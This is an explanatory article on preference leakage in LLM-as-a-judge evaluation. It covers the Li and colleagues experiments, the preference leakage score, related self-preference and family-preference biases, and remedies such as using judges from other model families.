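# Remedies for preference leakage in LLM judging: independent judges, larger judges and auditing the judge

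## What is preference leakage, and when are two models related?

Preference leakage is an inflated test score that a model gets when the language model grading it is related to the one that wrote its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues named the problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025), which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Preference leakage requires two common practices: training a model on text that a language model wrote, and grading it with a language model.

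### From generator to student to judge

Many of the tasks people give to chatbots have no answer key. A program can check whether a model picked option B, but not whether its travel blog post is engaging. People can judge that, but it takes time and money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore studied a substitute, the LLM judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade other models' answers. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. LLM judges now rank models on public leaderboards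 and guide development decisions.

Developers also use the same strong models to write training data. They send thousands of prompts to one model (the generator), collect its answers, and fine-tune a smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. This is much cheaper than paying people to write the answers.

Li and colleagues tested how a model judges its own "student", a model fine-tuned on its answers. They started with the pre-trained version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, so that earlier tuning on another model's answers couldn't affect the result. They fine-tuned one copy on answers to 30,000 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another on answers to the same prompts from Google's Gemini-1.5-flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 open-ended questions. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini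 gave that student 36.8% on the same pairs of answers. The gap doesn't show which judge was wrong, or by how much, because Gemini was also judging its own student.

Judges also score related models in public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge, and Li and colleagues found that these benchmarks also listed models distilled from GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

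### The definition

Write $G$ for the generator, $S$ for the student and $J$ for the judge. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the student's answer to it, and $S_J(y \mid x)$ the score that the judge gives this answer. The sign $\sim$ means "is related to". In slightly simplified notation, preference leakage occurs when

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\,S_J(y \mid x)\;\middle|\;G \sim J\,\right] \;>\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,S_{J'}(y \mid x)\;\middle|\;G \not\sim J'\,\right]
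$$

where the average runs over prompts and over the student's answers. In words: the student scores higher on average under a judge related to its generator than under a second judge, $J'$, that has no such relation.

The inequality means little unless $J'$ is about as good at assessing quality as $J$, a condition that Li and colleagues attach to it. Suppose GPT-4o rates a student's proofs highly and a much weaker unrelated model rates them poorly. The weaker model may have failed to follow the proofs, in which case the inequality would hold without any leakage. A drop in score after replacing a strong related judge with a weak unrelated one is therefore little evidence of leakage. The condition is also hard to verify, since comparing the ability of two judges requires an outside standard, usually human labels.

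Two equally able judges can still differ in strictness. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that one judge may be consistently more lenient than another, and a lenient judge would satisfy the inequality for every student, related or not. Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem, because a judge that has to divide the wins between two models can't favor both.

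### Three relations

Li and colleagues count a generator and a judge as related in three cases.

- **Same model.** The generator and the judge are one and the same, as when GPT-4o writes the training answers and then grades the student.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two descends from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it from the other's weights or because it learned from the other's outputs. The descent can run in either direction.
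- **Same family.** The two share an architecture and much of their pre-training data, like GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo.

A model can be related to a judge by inheritance even when several training steps separate them. In one experiment, a Mistral model already trained on a judge's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral student. The judge still favoured the new student, even though the student had not been trained on any text the judge wrote.

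These relations overlap, and a model's name is a poor guide to them. Vicuna, for example, is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on output from OpenAI's models, so it is related to the Llama models by architecture and to OpenAI's by training data. If a developer used Vicuna as a generator, GPT-4 would be a related judge, although the two come from different organisations. Some relations are also closer than others. In the experiments, leakage was weaker within a family than under the closer relations, and weakest between different series of one family.

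Developers seldom disclose what they trained their models on, so calling two models "independent" can only mean that no relation between them is known. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a system that uses one judge to supply the training signal and a separate judge to evaluate. Even there, the researchers concede that "leakage-free" describes their experimental framework, not the models' pre-training data.

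### Neighbouring problems

Test-set contamination, often called data leakage, is an older concern than preference leakage. It occurs when test questions appear in the training data, so the model can reproduce the answers from memory. New questions remove that advantage but don't reduce preference leakage, because a student model that has learned its generator's style will answer any question in that style.

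Self-preference is closer to preference leakage. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs above those of others when human annotators consider them equally good. A year earlier, Zheng and colleagues had seen hints of it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to settle the matter. In preference leakage, the judge favours answers written by another model that was trained on text from the judge or a related model.

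Family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate other models of its own family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a judge's scores from human scores of the same answers, with one extra term for the judge's own outputs and another for its relatives' outputs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed both self-preference and family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated the family effect by never showing a judge its own text. Across four open families and 9,312 judgments, answers received on average 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from the other judges. The paper distinguishes this effect from preference leakage because its models formed a fixed panel and did not train on one another's data. By contrast, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs belongs to a different family from a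 GPT-4o judge and is related to it only through that training data.

These biases can add up. If a small Llama model is trained on a large Llama model's answers and then judged by that large model, it stands to gain from both family preference and preference leakage, and its score alone won't show how much each contributed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar mixed case among models that handle images as well as text. LLaVA-1.5, acting as judge, tended to favour its successors, probably because they inherit large parts of its training pipeline.

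### How a preference could travel through training data

Li and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the student inherits its generator's style, format and wording along with the content, because fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the whole answer. A judge related to the generator has similar preferences, so it gives the student credit for features that have no bearing on quality.

For this to work, models must have distinctive writing styles, and they do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that told ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. They also found that many of these quirks pass to a model trained on another model's text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) looked for such quirks in student models, each trained on text from one of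 five generators. Recurring sequences of parts of speech in a student's writing identified its generator roughly 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

To test whether judges respond to these inherited surface features, Li and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before judging. Each rewrite was meant to remove one feature and keep the content the same. For GPT and Gemini, their measure of leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, to 9.8% without the format and to 11.2% without the wording. For LLaMA and Gemini the largest drop was smaller, from 18.8% to 14.5%. This is decent evidence that surface features account for part of the effect, but it doesn't show that they account for all of it, and the rewriting model presumably added its own style to every answer. Some of the remaining leakage may come from something deeper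 than style, since Sun and colleagues could still identify the source model with over 90% accuracy after another model had rephrased or translated the text.

A judge may also favour text because it is familiar. Familiarity can be measured by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges favour low-perplexity text more than humans do, whether or not the judge wrote it. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge shrank the family effect by 61%, a figure they treat as descriptive and not as proof of cause. Familiarity might also explain preference leakage from a model to its students, but this is still a conjecture. In the one direct check, Wadhwa and colleagues found that generators do not reliably assign low perplexity to their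 own students' text, and Google's Gemma model assigned much higher perplexity to summaries from its own student. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because the students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 whose text may have high perplexity for any modern model.

### Can a judge recognise its own students?

If judges favoured their students because they recognised them, one could screen for bias by asking judges to identify their students' answers. There is some evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of humans and two other models with 73.5% accuracy, and when Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to get better or worse at recognition, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports stronger self-preference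 on answers that a judge identified as its own.

Li and colleagues adapted the test to student models. They told each judge that some answers came from a model trained on data the judge had produced. They then asked the judge either whether its student had written a given answer or which of two answers its student had written.

| Recognition accuracy | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5 | LLaMA-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
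| Shown one answer | 41.0% | 53.2% | 41.8% |
| Shown two answers | 52.0% | 44.2% | 29.8% |

Random guessing between two answers would score 50%. The researchers interpret all six results as roughly random guessing, which is fair for most of them, but LLaMA's 29.8% is oddly low. If the test was balanced, reversing all of LLaMA's choices would have scored about 70%, so the model may have detected a real difference between the students but attributed it to the wrong one.

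The students' answers do differ in detectable ways. The researchers also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018 often used as a text classifier, on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. It told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. BERT had some advantage over the judges because it learned from labelled examples and they had none. Panickssery and colleagues had already shown that such training can make a large difference. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time.

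Newer models are no better without such training. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written a given text. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, which is about chance. On the longer texts, only four of the ten ever named themselves as the author, and nearly 98% of all guesses named a GPT or Claude model.

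A judge's bias towards a student has to be detected by comparing its verdicts with those of humans or other judges. There is no point in asking the judge whether it is biased. The student was trained separately, usually after the judge, so the judge has no record of that training. It can only go by resemblance, which it reports badly. A judge that answers "no" may still be biased, because a model can prefer a text without recognising where it came from.

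### The usual advice

In *Preference Leakage*, a short blog summary of the paper for practitioners, Xie (2026) recommends taking the judge from an independent model, preferring larger judges because they are generally more stable, and measuring the bias on open-ended tasks before trusting the score.

The three remedies are not equally well supported. Li and colleagues compared closer and more distant relations between generator and judge, which bears on using independent judges. They also tried several corrections on human-labelled data, and the one that worked best estimated the judge's bias from a held-out set of similar cases, which bears on auditing the judge. They varied the size of the student, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that smaller students generally showed more leakage, but they did not compare small and large versions of a judge. The advice to use larger judges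 appears in Xie's summary without a supporting experiment, so any case for it has to come from other work.

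## How is preference leakage measured, and how large is it?

### The main experiment

The two Mistral students that GPT-4o and Gemini judged so differently were part of a larger experiment. Li and colleagues also had a third model, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B, answer the same prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, on each of the three sets of answers, producing six students.

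Each student competed only against students with the same base model, so two competitors differed only in which generator's answers they were trained on. All three generators then judged every pair of students on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions. The judges all read the same answers, so any differences between their verdicts come from the judges rather than the students.

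### The preference leakage score

Li and colleagues condense the verdicts of two judges into one number, the preference leakage score (PLS). Let $i$ and $j$ be two generators that also act as judges, and let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$. A student's win rate under its own generator is then $WR(i,i)$. The score is

$$
\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i)-AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)}+\frac{WR(j,j)-AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right]
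$$

$$
AVG(i,j)=\frac{WR(i,i)+WR(i,j)}{2}
$$

For each student, preference leakage is measured as the percentage by which the win rate from its own generator exceeds the average of its win rates from the two judges. The overall score is the mean of the two students' percentages.

The paper's worked example uses the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o's student got a win rate of 55.1% from GPT-4o and 36.8% from Gemini. These average 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% above that in relative terms. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o. These average 54.05%, and 63.2% is 16.9% above that. The PLS is the mean of the two relative differences, 18.4%.

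The formula looks more complicated than it is. AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties, so one student's wins are the other's losses, and two of the four win rates are redundant. Write $a$ for the first student's win rate under its own generator and $b$ for its win rate under the other judge. The second student then gets $1-b$ from its own generator and $1-a$ from the other judge. The first fraction in the formula becomes $(a-b)/(a+b)$, the second becomes $(a-b)/(2-a-b)$, and their mean is

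$$
\mathrm{PLS}=\frac{a-b}{(a+b)(2-a-b)}
$$

When the contest is close to even, $a+b$ and the whole denominator are both close to 1, so the PLS is roughly $a-b$, the change in a student's win rate when one judge replaces the other. In the worked example, that change is 18.3 percentage points and the PLS is 18.4%. A PLS of 18% therefore means swapping the judge moves about 18 wins in every 100 from one student to the other.

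In lopsided contests, the PLS is larger than the change in win rate. If a student wins 15% of comparisons under one judge and 5% under the other, its win rate changes by 10 points, but the PLS is 27.8%. Ties can also make the PLS larger than the change in win rate if they count for neither side. If each judge calls 20% of comparisons a tie and awards 45% to its own student and 35% to the other, the change is again 10 points, and the PLS is 12.5%. Arena-Hard allows ties, so part of the difference between its scores and those of AlpacaEval 2.0 may come from how the PLS is calculated.

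### What a PLS leaves open

Like the raw win rates, a PLS doesn't show which of the two judges is biased. Suppose human readers would have given the first student a win rate of $t$. The gap between the judges then splits into two errors:

$$
a-b=(a-t)+(t-b)
$$

The first term is the first judge's error in favour of its own student, and the second term is the other judge's error in favour of its own. The score depends only on their sum. If people would have given GPT-4o's student 55.1%, GPT-4o was right and Gemini accounts for the whole gap. If they would have given it 36.8%, GPT-4o accounts for the whole gap. If they would have given it 60%, GPT-4o underrated its own student, yet the PLS is still 18.4%. The third judge, LLaMA-3.3, had trained neither student, so its verdicts might have helped show which judge was biased, but the formula leaves them out.

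By the same arithmetic, a PLS near zero does not show that the judges are unbiased. If both judges overstate the first student's win rate by 15 points, then $a=b$ and the PLS is zero. Two judges with the same preferences will always produce a low PLS, whether or not those preferences are good.

A high preference leakage score (PLS) does not necessarily mean the judge is wrong. A model that scores thorough answers highly will presumably write thorough answers too, and a student trained on them will learn to do the same. A second judge that prefers short answers will give that student lower scores. Whether the first judge is wrong depends on what readers want, which has to be determined with human labels.

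Li and colleagues did collect some. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, with an average agreement of 78.6%, and the majority decided. Against this standard, Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its students, GPT-4o came second and LLaMA-3.3 showed the least. With 100 questions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the order is tentative. (For their tests of corrections they switched to another measure, Error Bias, which uses human labels throughout.)

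### Results by pair of judges

The researchers later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth model, which gives six pairs of judges.

| Judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | -1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
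| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | -4.4% | -2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, scores for the three original pairs range from -0.1% (GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, with Mistral students) to 27.9% (GPT-4o and Gemini, with Qwen students). Most pairs do show leakage, as the paper concludes, but every large score among the original pairs involves Gemini. The Claude results are therefore valuable, because GPT-4o and Claude disagree by 10 to 12% with no Gemini model present.

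A PLS describes a pair of judges, so nobody can infer a single judge's bias from it. If Gemini were simply a biased judge and LLaMA-3.3 a fair one, each judge should add a roughly constant amount to every pair it belongs to. For the Mistral students, the three original averages would fit contributions of about 20 points from Gemini, 4 from GPT-4o and -4 from LLaMA-3.3. The Claude pairs don't fit, because Claude would have to contribute about 7 points alongside GPT-4o, -8 alongside Gemini and nothing alongside LLaMA-3.3. The results for the Qwen students are similar.

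### How stable are the numbers?

Li and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether chance could explain the leakage on Arena-Hard. They resampled the 500 questions with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the PLS each time. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the PLS was above zero with p < 0.001 for both base models. For LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini, it was above zero with p < 0.001 for the Qwen students and p < 0.01 for the Mistral students. They found no significant leakage for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3.

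The bootstrap and main results disagree on one entry, LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini with Mistral students, which is 7.4% in the bootstrap results and 13.1% in the main results. Three repeated runs averaged 12.9%, so 7.4% is probably wrong. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about 1.1 points at most.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters far more than this. Rewriting the judging prompts raised the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, with the same students and questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, no pair's score changed by more than 2.6 points. The clear cases of leakage stayed clear under both prompts, so the finding that leakage exists holds. Its size on Arena-Hard is much less certain, and a difference of a few points between two conditions on that benchmark means little.

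Language also affected the score. With Chinese training data, Chinese versions of both benchmarks and Qwen-3-8B as the student, the average PLS for GPT-4o and Gemini was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. The Chinese average combines two very different scores: 12.3% on AlpacaEval and 51.8% on Arena-Hard, the highest in the paper.

### When is leakage larger?

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up experiments only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. This pair has strong leakage, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the absolute figures. Several features of the training and the test raised the leakage score, as did a close relation between generator and judge.

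The preference leakage score (PLS) varied with how the model learned from the generator's answers. It averaged 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, as in the main experiment, and 5.2% with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. When the researchers put four of the generator's answers in the prompt as examples instead of training on its data, the score was -2.7%.

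The researchers relate the low DPO figure to earlier findings that pairwise training reduces memorisation. But their two training setups also differed in what the generator supplied. For supervised fine-tuning, it wrote 30,000 complete answers. For DPO, the researchers first trained the student on human-written data, then took two answers to each prompt and asked the generator only which was better, so the student could learn from the generator's choices but not from its prose. If leakage travels mainly through style and format, this difference alone could explain most of the drop. It is still a little surprising that training a model directly on a judge's preferences produced so little bias in that judge. The paper doesn't test DPO on answers that the generator wrote itself, or reinforcement learning with the judge as the source of reward, so the result may not hold for either.

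Developers often mix one model's output with other material, so the researchers tested how leakage changes with the generator's share of the training data. They kept the training set at 30,000 examples and took 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from the generator. The rest was either human-written text or answers from a variety of other models. Leakage rose with the generator's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Diluting the data therefore reduces leakage without removing it, and a developer who used only a modest amount of a model's text still has reason to avoid that model as a judge.

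The extra leakage in small student models is modest. The average PLS fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion in the LLaMA-3 series, and from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion in the Qwen-3 series. In the Qwen-2.5 series, the score did not fall steadily with size. It peaked at 35.4% for the 3-billion model and was slightly higher for the 14-billion model than for the 7-billion one.

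Li and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn only the features that recur in every answer, such as the format, and that these features mislead the judge. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. In an appendix they write that more powerful students tend to show more leakage, which contradicts their scaling results. They may have had the main experiment in mind, where the Qwen students scored higher than the smaller Mistral students, but those students differed in base model as well as size. The largest student had 14 billion parameters, so we don't know how far the trend extends to much larger models.

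GPT-4o sorted the test questions by type, and the researchers calculated a PLS for each type. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for programming and writing, which the paper counts as subjective because they allow more than one good answer. A plausible explanation is that a judge has less need to rely on how an answer looks when it can check the result.

The passage's last sentence states that leakage is more significant in objective questions, which may mislead readers. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the heading above it, the results it summarises and the paper's conclusion.

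GPT-4o also categorized the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. Leakage was lower where the reasons concerned completeness and higher where they concerned fairness. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of question types, because the reasons a judge gives may not be the ones that determined its verdict.

### Does leakage change real leaderboards?

A controlled experiment with six student models doesn't show how much damage leakage does in practice, so Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's ranking of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the same models' ranking on LMArena, where people vote on pairs of answers. If GPT-4 favours models trained on GPT output, those models should rank higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena.

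Three Vicuna models gained 1.33 places on average, and GPT-4 Preview, the judge itself, gained one. From this the paper concludes that preference leakage substantially affects real leaderboards, even more than self-preference does.

The evidence is too thin to support that. An average of 1.33 places over three models is only four places in total, and the comparison with self-preference rests on a third of a place and a single model. The two rankings use different questions as well as different judges, so many models will shift by a place or two for unrelated reasons. The paper doesn't report how much unrelated models typically moved, so a reader can't tell whether 1.33 places is unusual. A better test would have a second judge score the same leaderboard answers, but the researchers considered re-judging whole leaderboards too expensive.

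### Newer judges

GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and LLaMA-3.3 all date from 2024, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini-2.0 as a judge in their rewriting experiment because Gemini-1.5 was no longer available. GPT and Gemini still showed clear leakage in that experiment before any rewriting, so the effect persisted after at least one change of model.

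Direct tests on models from 2026 are scarce. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, describe one that found no leakage. To build a small model that could coach trainee dental hygienists, they had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching conversations and fine-tuned Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both scored the results on seven criteria. The researchers reasoned that if Claude favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should rise relative to GPT's for both models as the training set grew. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, the difference between Claude's and GPT's scores grew by 0.109 for the Qwen model but shrank by 0.053 for the Granite model. No criterion moved in the predicted direction for both.

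This is weak evidence that leakage has gone away. Every training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, so the experiment varied the amount of that text but kept its share at 100%. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach a student Claude's style, the bias would be present at all three sizes and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Claude rated correctness higher than GPT did at every size, by 0.06 to 0.20, which could reflect leakage or just stricter grading by GPT. Separating the two would require a second student with the same base model, trained on another generator's answers, as in the 2024 experiment. Expert labels would also help, but DeShong and colleagues had none.

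There is better evidence on whether judges still favour their own kind of text, which is a precondition for leakage. Some newer judges clearly do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measured how much more a judge preferred a related model's answers than humans did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges. The remaining excess was 5.3 points when GPT-5 judged GPT-4o-mini and 7.6 points when Claude Sonnet 4 judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

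Not all judges favor their own answers. *TraceDance* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents behave, reports a self-preference of 0.22 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where an answer needs 4 to pass, and essentially no self-preference for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol was a strict judge overall but graded its own answers less strictly.

The largest recent figure comes from *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models go beyond what a user asked for. In one of its three categories, GPT-5.5 led the runner-up by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, 8.2 points under Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 under Kimi-K2.6. Almost all of the change was in GPT-5.5's score, which fell from 52.9% under GPT-5.4 to 35.7% and 33.7% under the other two judges. The runner-up's score hardly changed (27.4%, 27.5% and 28.7%), so GPT-5.4 scoring all models leniently can't explain the larger lead. GPT-5.5 still came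 first under all three judges.

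## Does a judge from another model family remove the bias?

A judge from another model family can't reward its own style in a student that never learned that style, which is a good reason to use one. But the judge may still be related to the model that generated the student's training data, and even an unrelated judge may have other preferences that distort the score just as much.

### How leakage falls with distance

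Li and colleagues tested whether a judge less closely related to the generator is less biased. They used their usual comparison between Mistral students trained on outputs from GPT-4o and from Gemini-1.5-flash, varied the relation between generator and judge, and recalculated the preference leakage score (PLS). For evenly matched students, the PLS is roughly the number of wins in every hundred that switch from one student to the other when one judge replaces the other.

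| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The inheritance results show that bias can remain even when the judge and the generator come from different model families. In these two conditions, the judge was GPT-4o and the generator was a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o's answers, a link that the models' names don't reveal. The average leakage was nearly as high as when GPT-4o wrote the student's training data itself, and on AlpacaEval it was higher. Using new prompts for that data didn't weaken the effect, so the student must have learned general tendencies and not just particular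 answers.

Using a sibling of the generator as the judge helped much more. The average fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro as judges. Weak judging probably doesn't explain the drop, since Gemini-1.5-pro is the larger sibling of the Flash model it replaced.

The 2.8% for older series is harder to interpret. The judges were GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro, which were more distant from the generators and also worse at judging. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to differences in architecture and training data, but the definition of preference leakage requires judges of comparable ability, and this comparison doesn't meet that requirement. A judge that often can't tell which answer is better will produce win rates closer to 50% for every model, so the gap between two such judges will shrink whatever their biases.

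Noise alone probably doesn't explain the drop in the AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 2.2%. If a share $r$ of each judge's verdicts were coin tosses, the gap between the two judges' win rates would be multiplied by $1-r$. About 88% of the verdicts would have to be coin tosses to produce that drop, which is implausible for either model. But weaker judges may also respond to different features of an answer, such as its length, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of how closely the models are related.

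The table also has no row for two judges unrelated to either generator. Any two judges will disagree a little, so without that baseline we can't tell whether the 2.8% comes from leakage or ordinary disagreement.

### Siblings in the 2026 models

The generators and judges in that comparison all date from 2024 or earlier. For current models, the best evidence on siblings comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers appeared in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

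For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven judges. This comparison holds the answer fixed, so a model is not counted as biased merely because it writes well and ranks its own answers highly. Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26) out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

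Judges also ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't separate family preference from self-preference, because in half of the rankings behind it, a model ranked its own answer.

Still, the two averages together allow a rough separation. Let $x$ be the number of places by which a judge lifts its own answer, compared with judges from other families, and let $y$ be the same figure for its sibling's answer. The self-preference measure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, so it equals $x - y/7$. The family measure averages the two, so it equals $(x+y)/2$. Then

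$$
x-\frac{y}{7}=1.22, \qquad \frac{x+y}{2}=1.27
$$

which gives $x \approx 1.39$ and $y \approx 1.16$. If siblings had shown no preference at all, the family figure would have been about 0.6. This calculation assumes that both published averages weight all judges and answers equally, and it says nothing about any single family. But it does suggest that, across these eight models, replacing a judge with its sibling removes only a small part of the bias.

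That result is less encouraging than the drop from 23.6% to 8.9% in the Mistral experiment, but the two studies measured different things. The medical judges read answers written by the models themselves, while the Mistral judges read answers from students that were imperfect copies of their generators. A judge from the generator's family may favour a copy's answers less than the generator's own. Both results support choosing a judge from another family over a different judge from the same family.

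Some simpler remedies did not help in the medical study. When the researchers removed the five grading criteria and asked only for an overall ranking, self-preference was 1.26 places. When they named the author of every answer, it fell by about 0.09 places, so hiding the names offers no protection. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with a patient, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

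A judge that grades its own answers harshly can still be biased toward them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marked other models' answers down by even more.

None of these figures measures distance from the truth, because the outside judges also favored their own families' answers, which pushed everyone else's down. Part of each gap therefore comes from the outside judges. Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, and until they do, we can't say which judges were closest to clinical opinion.

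### Why do some pairs show no leakage?

The preference leakage score (PLS) was close to zero for two pairs of judges, GPT-4o with LLaMA-3.3 and LLaMA-3.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either these judges don't favour their own student models, or they have similar preferences, or their errors cancel out.

A third judge can help. The first version of the paper reported all three original judges' verdicts on every pair of students. The table below shows how often each judge preferred GPT-4o's student to LLaMA's. The Arena-Hard figures leave out ties because the judges declared them at very different rates.

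| Students and benchmark | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3 | Gemini-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 61.6% | 60.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 61.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 76.4% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.9% |

Leaving out ties matters most for the Qwen students on Arena-Hard. LLaMA-3.3 called 51.8% of those comparisons a tie and GPT-4o 29.6%, so both students won less often under LLaMA. The published PLS of 1.0% is the mean of 19% for GPT-4o's student and -17% for LLaMA's. When both judges picked a winner, they favoured GPT-4o's student at almost the same rate, which suggests that the two figures did not cancel out by luck.

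In all four rows, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 agree to within about two points, and Gemini scores LLaMA's student lower than either of them does. This fits with GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 both favoring LLaMA's style. So does an AlpacaEval comparison of Mistral students, in which GPT-4o gave LLaMA's student 43.1% of the wins against Gemini's, more than the 39.5% LLaMA-3.3 gave it. With Qwen students, GPT-4o gave LLaMA's student 50.1% and LLaMA-3.3 gave it 42.9%.

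Li and colleagues initially drew this conclusion. They argued that GPT-4 favors LLaMA models and, by extension, their students. They reported that GPT-4 picked LLaMA-2 as the winner in 79.5% of its contests with a group of other models, while people picked it in 73.6%. Against Claude-v1, the figures were 79.8% and 76.2%. Gaps of four to six points are weak evidence of a general preference, and the later version of the paper leaves the argument out of its main results.

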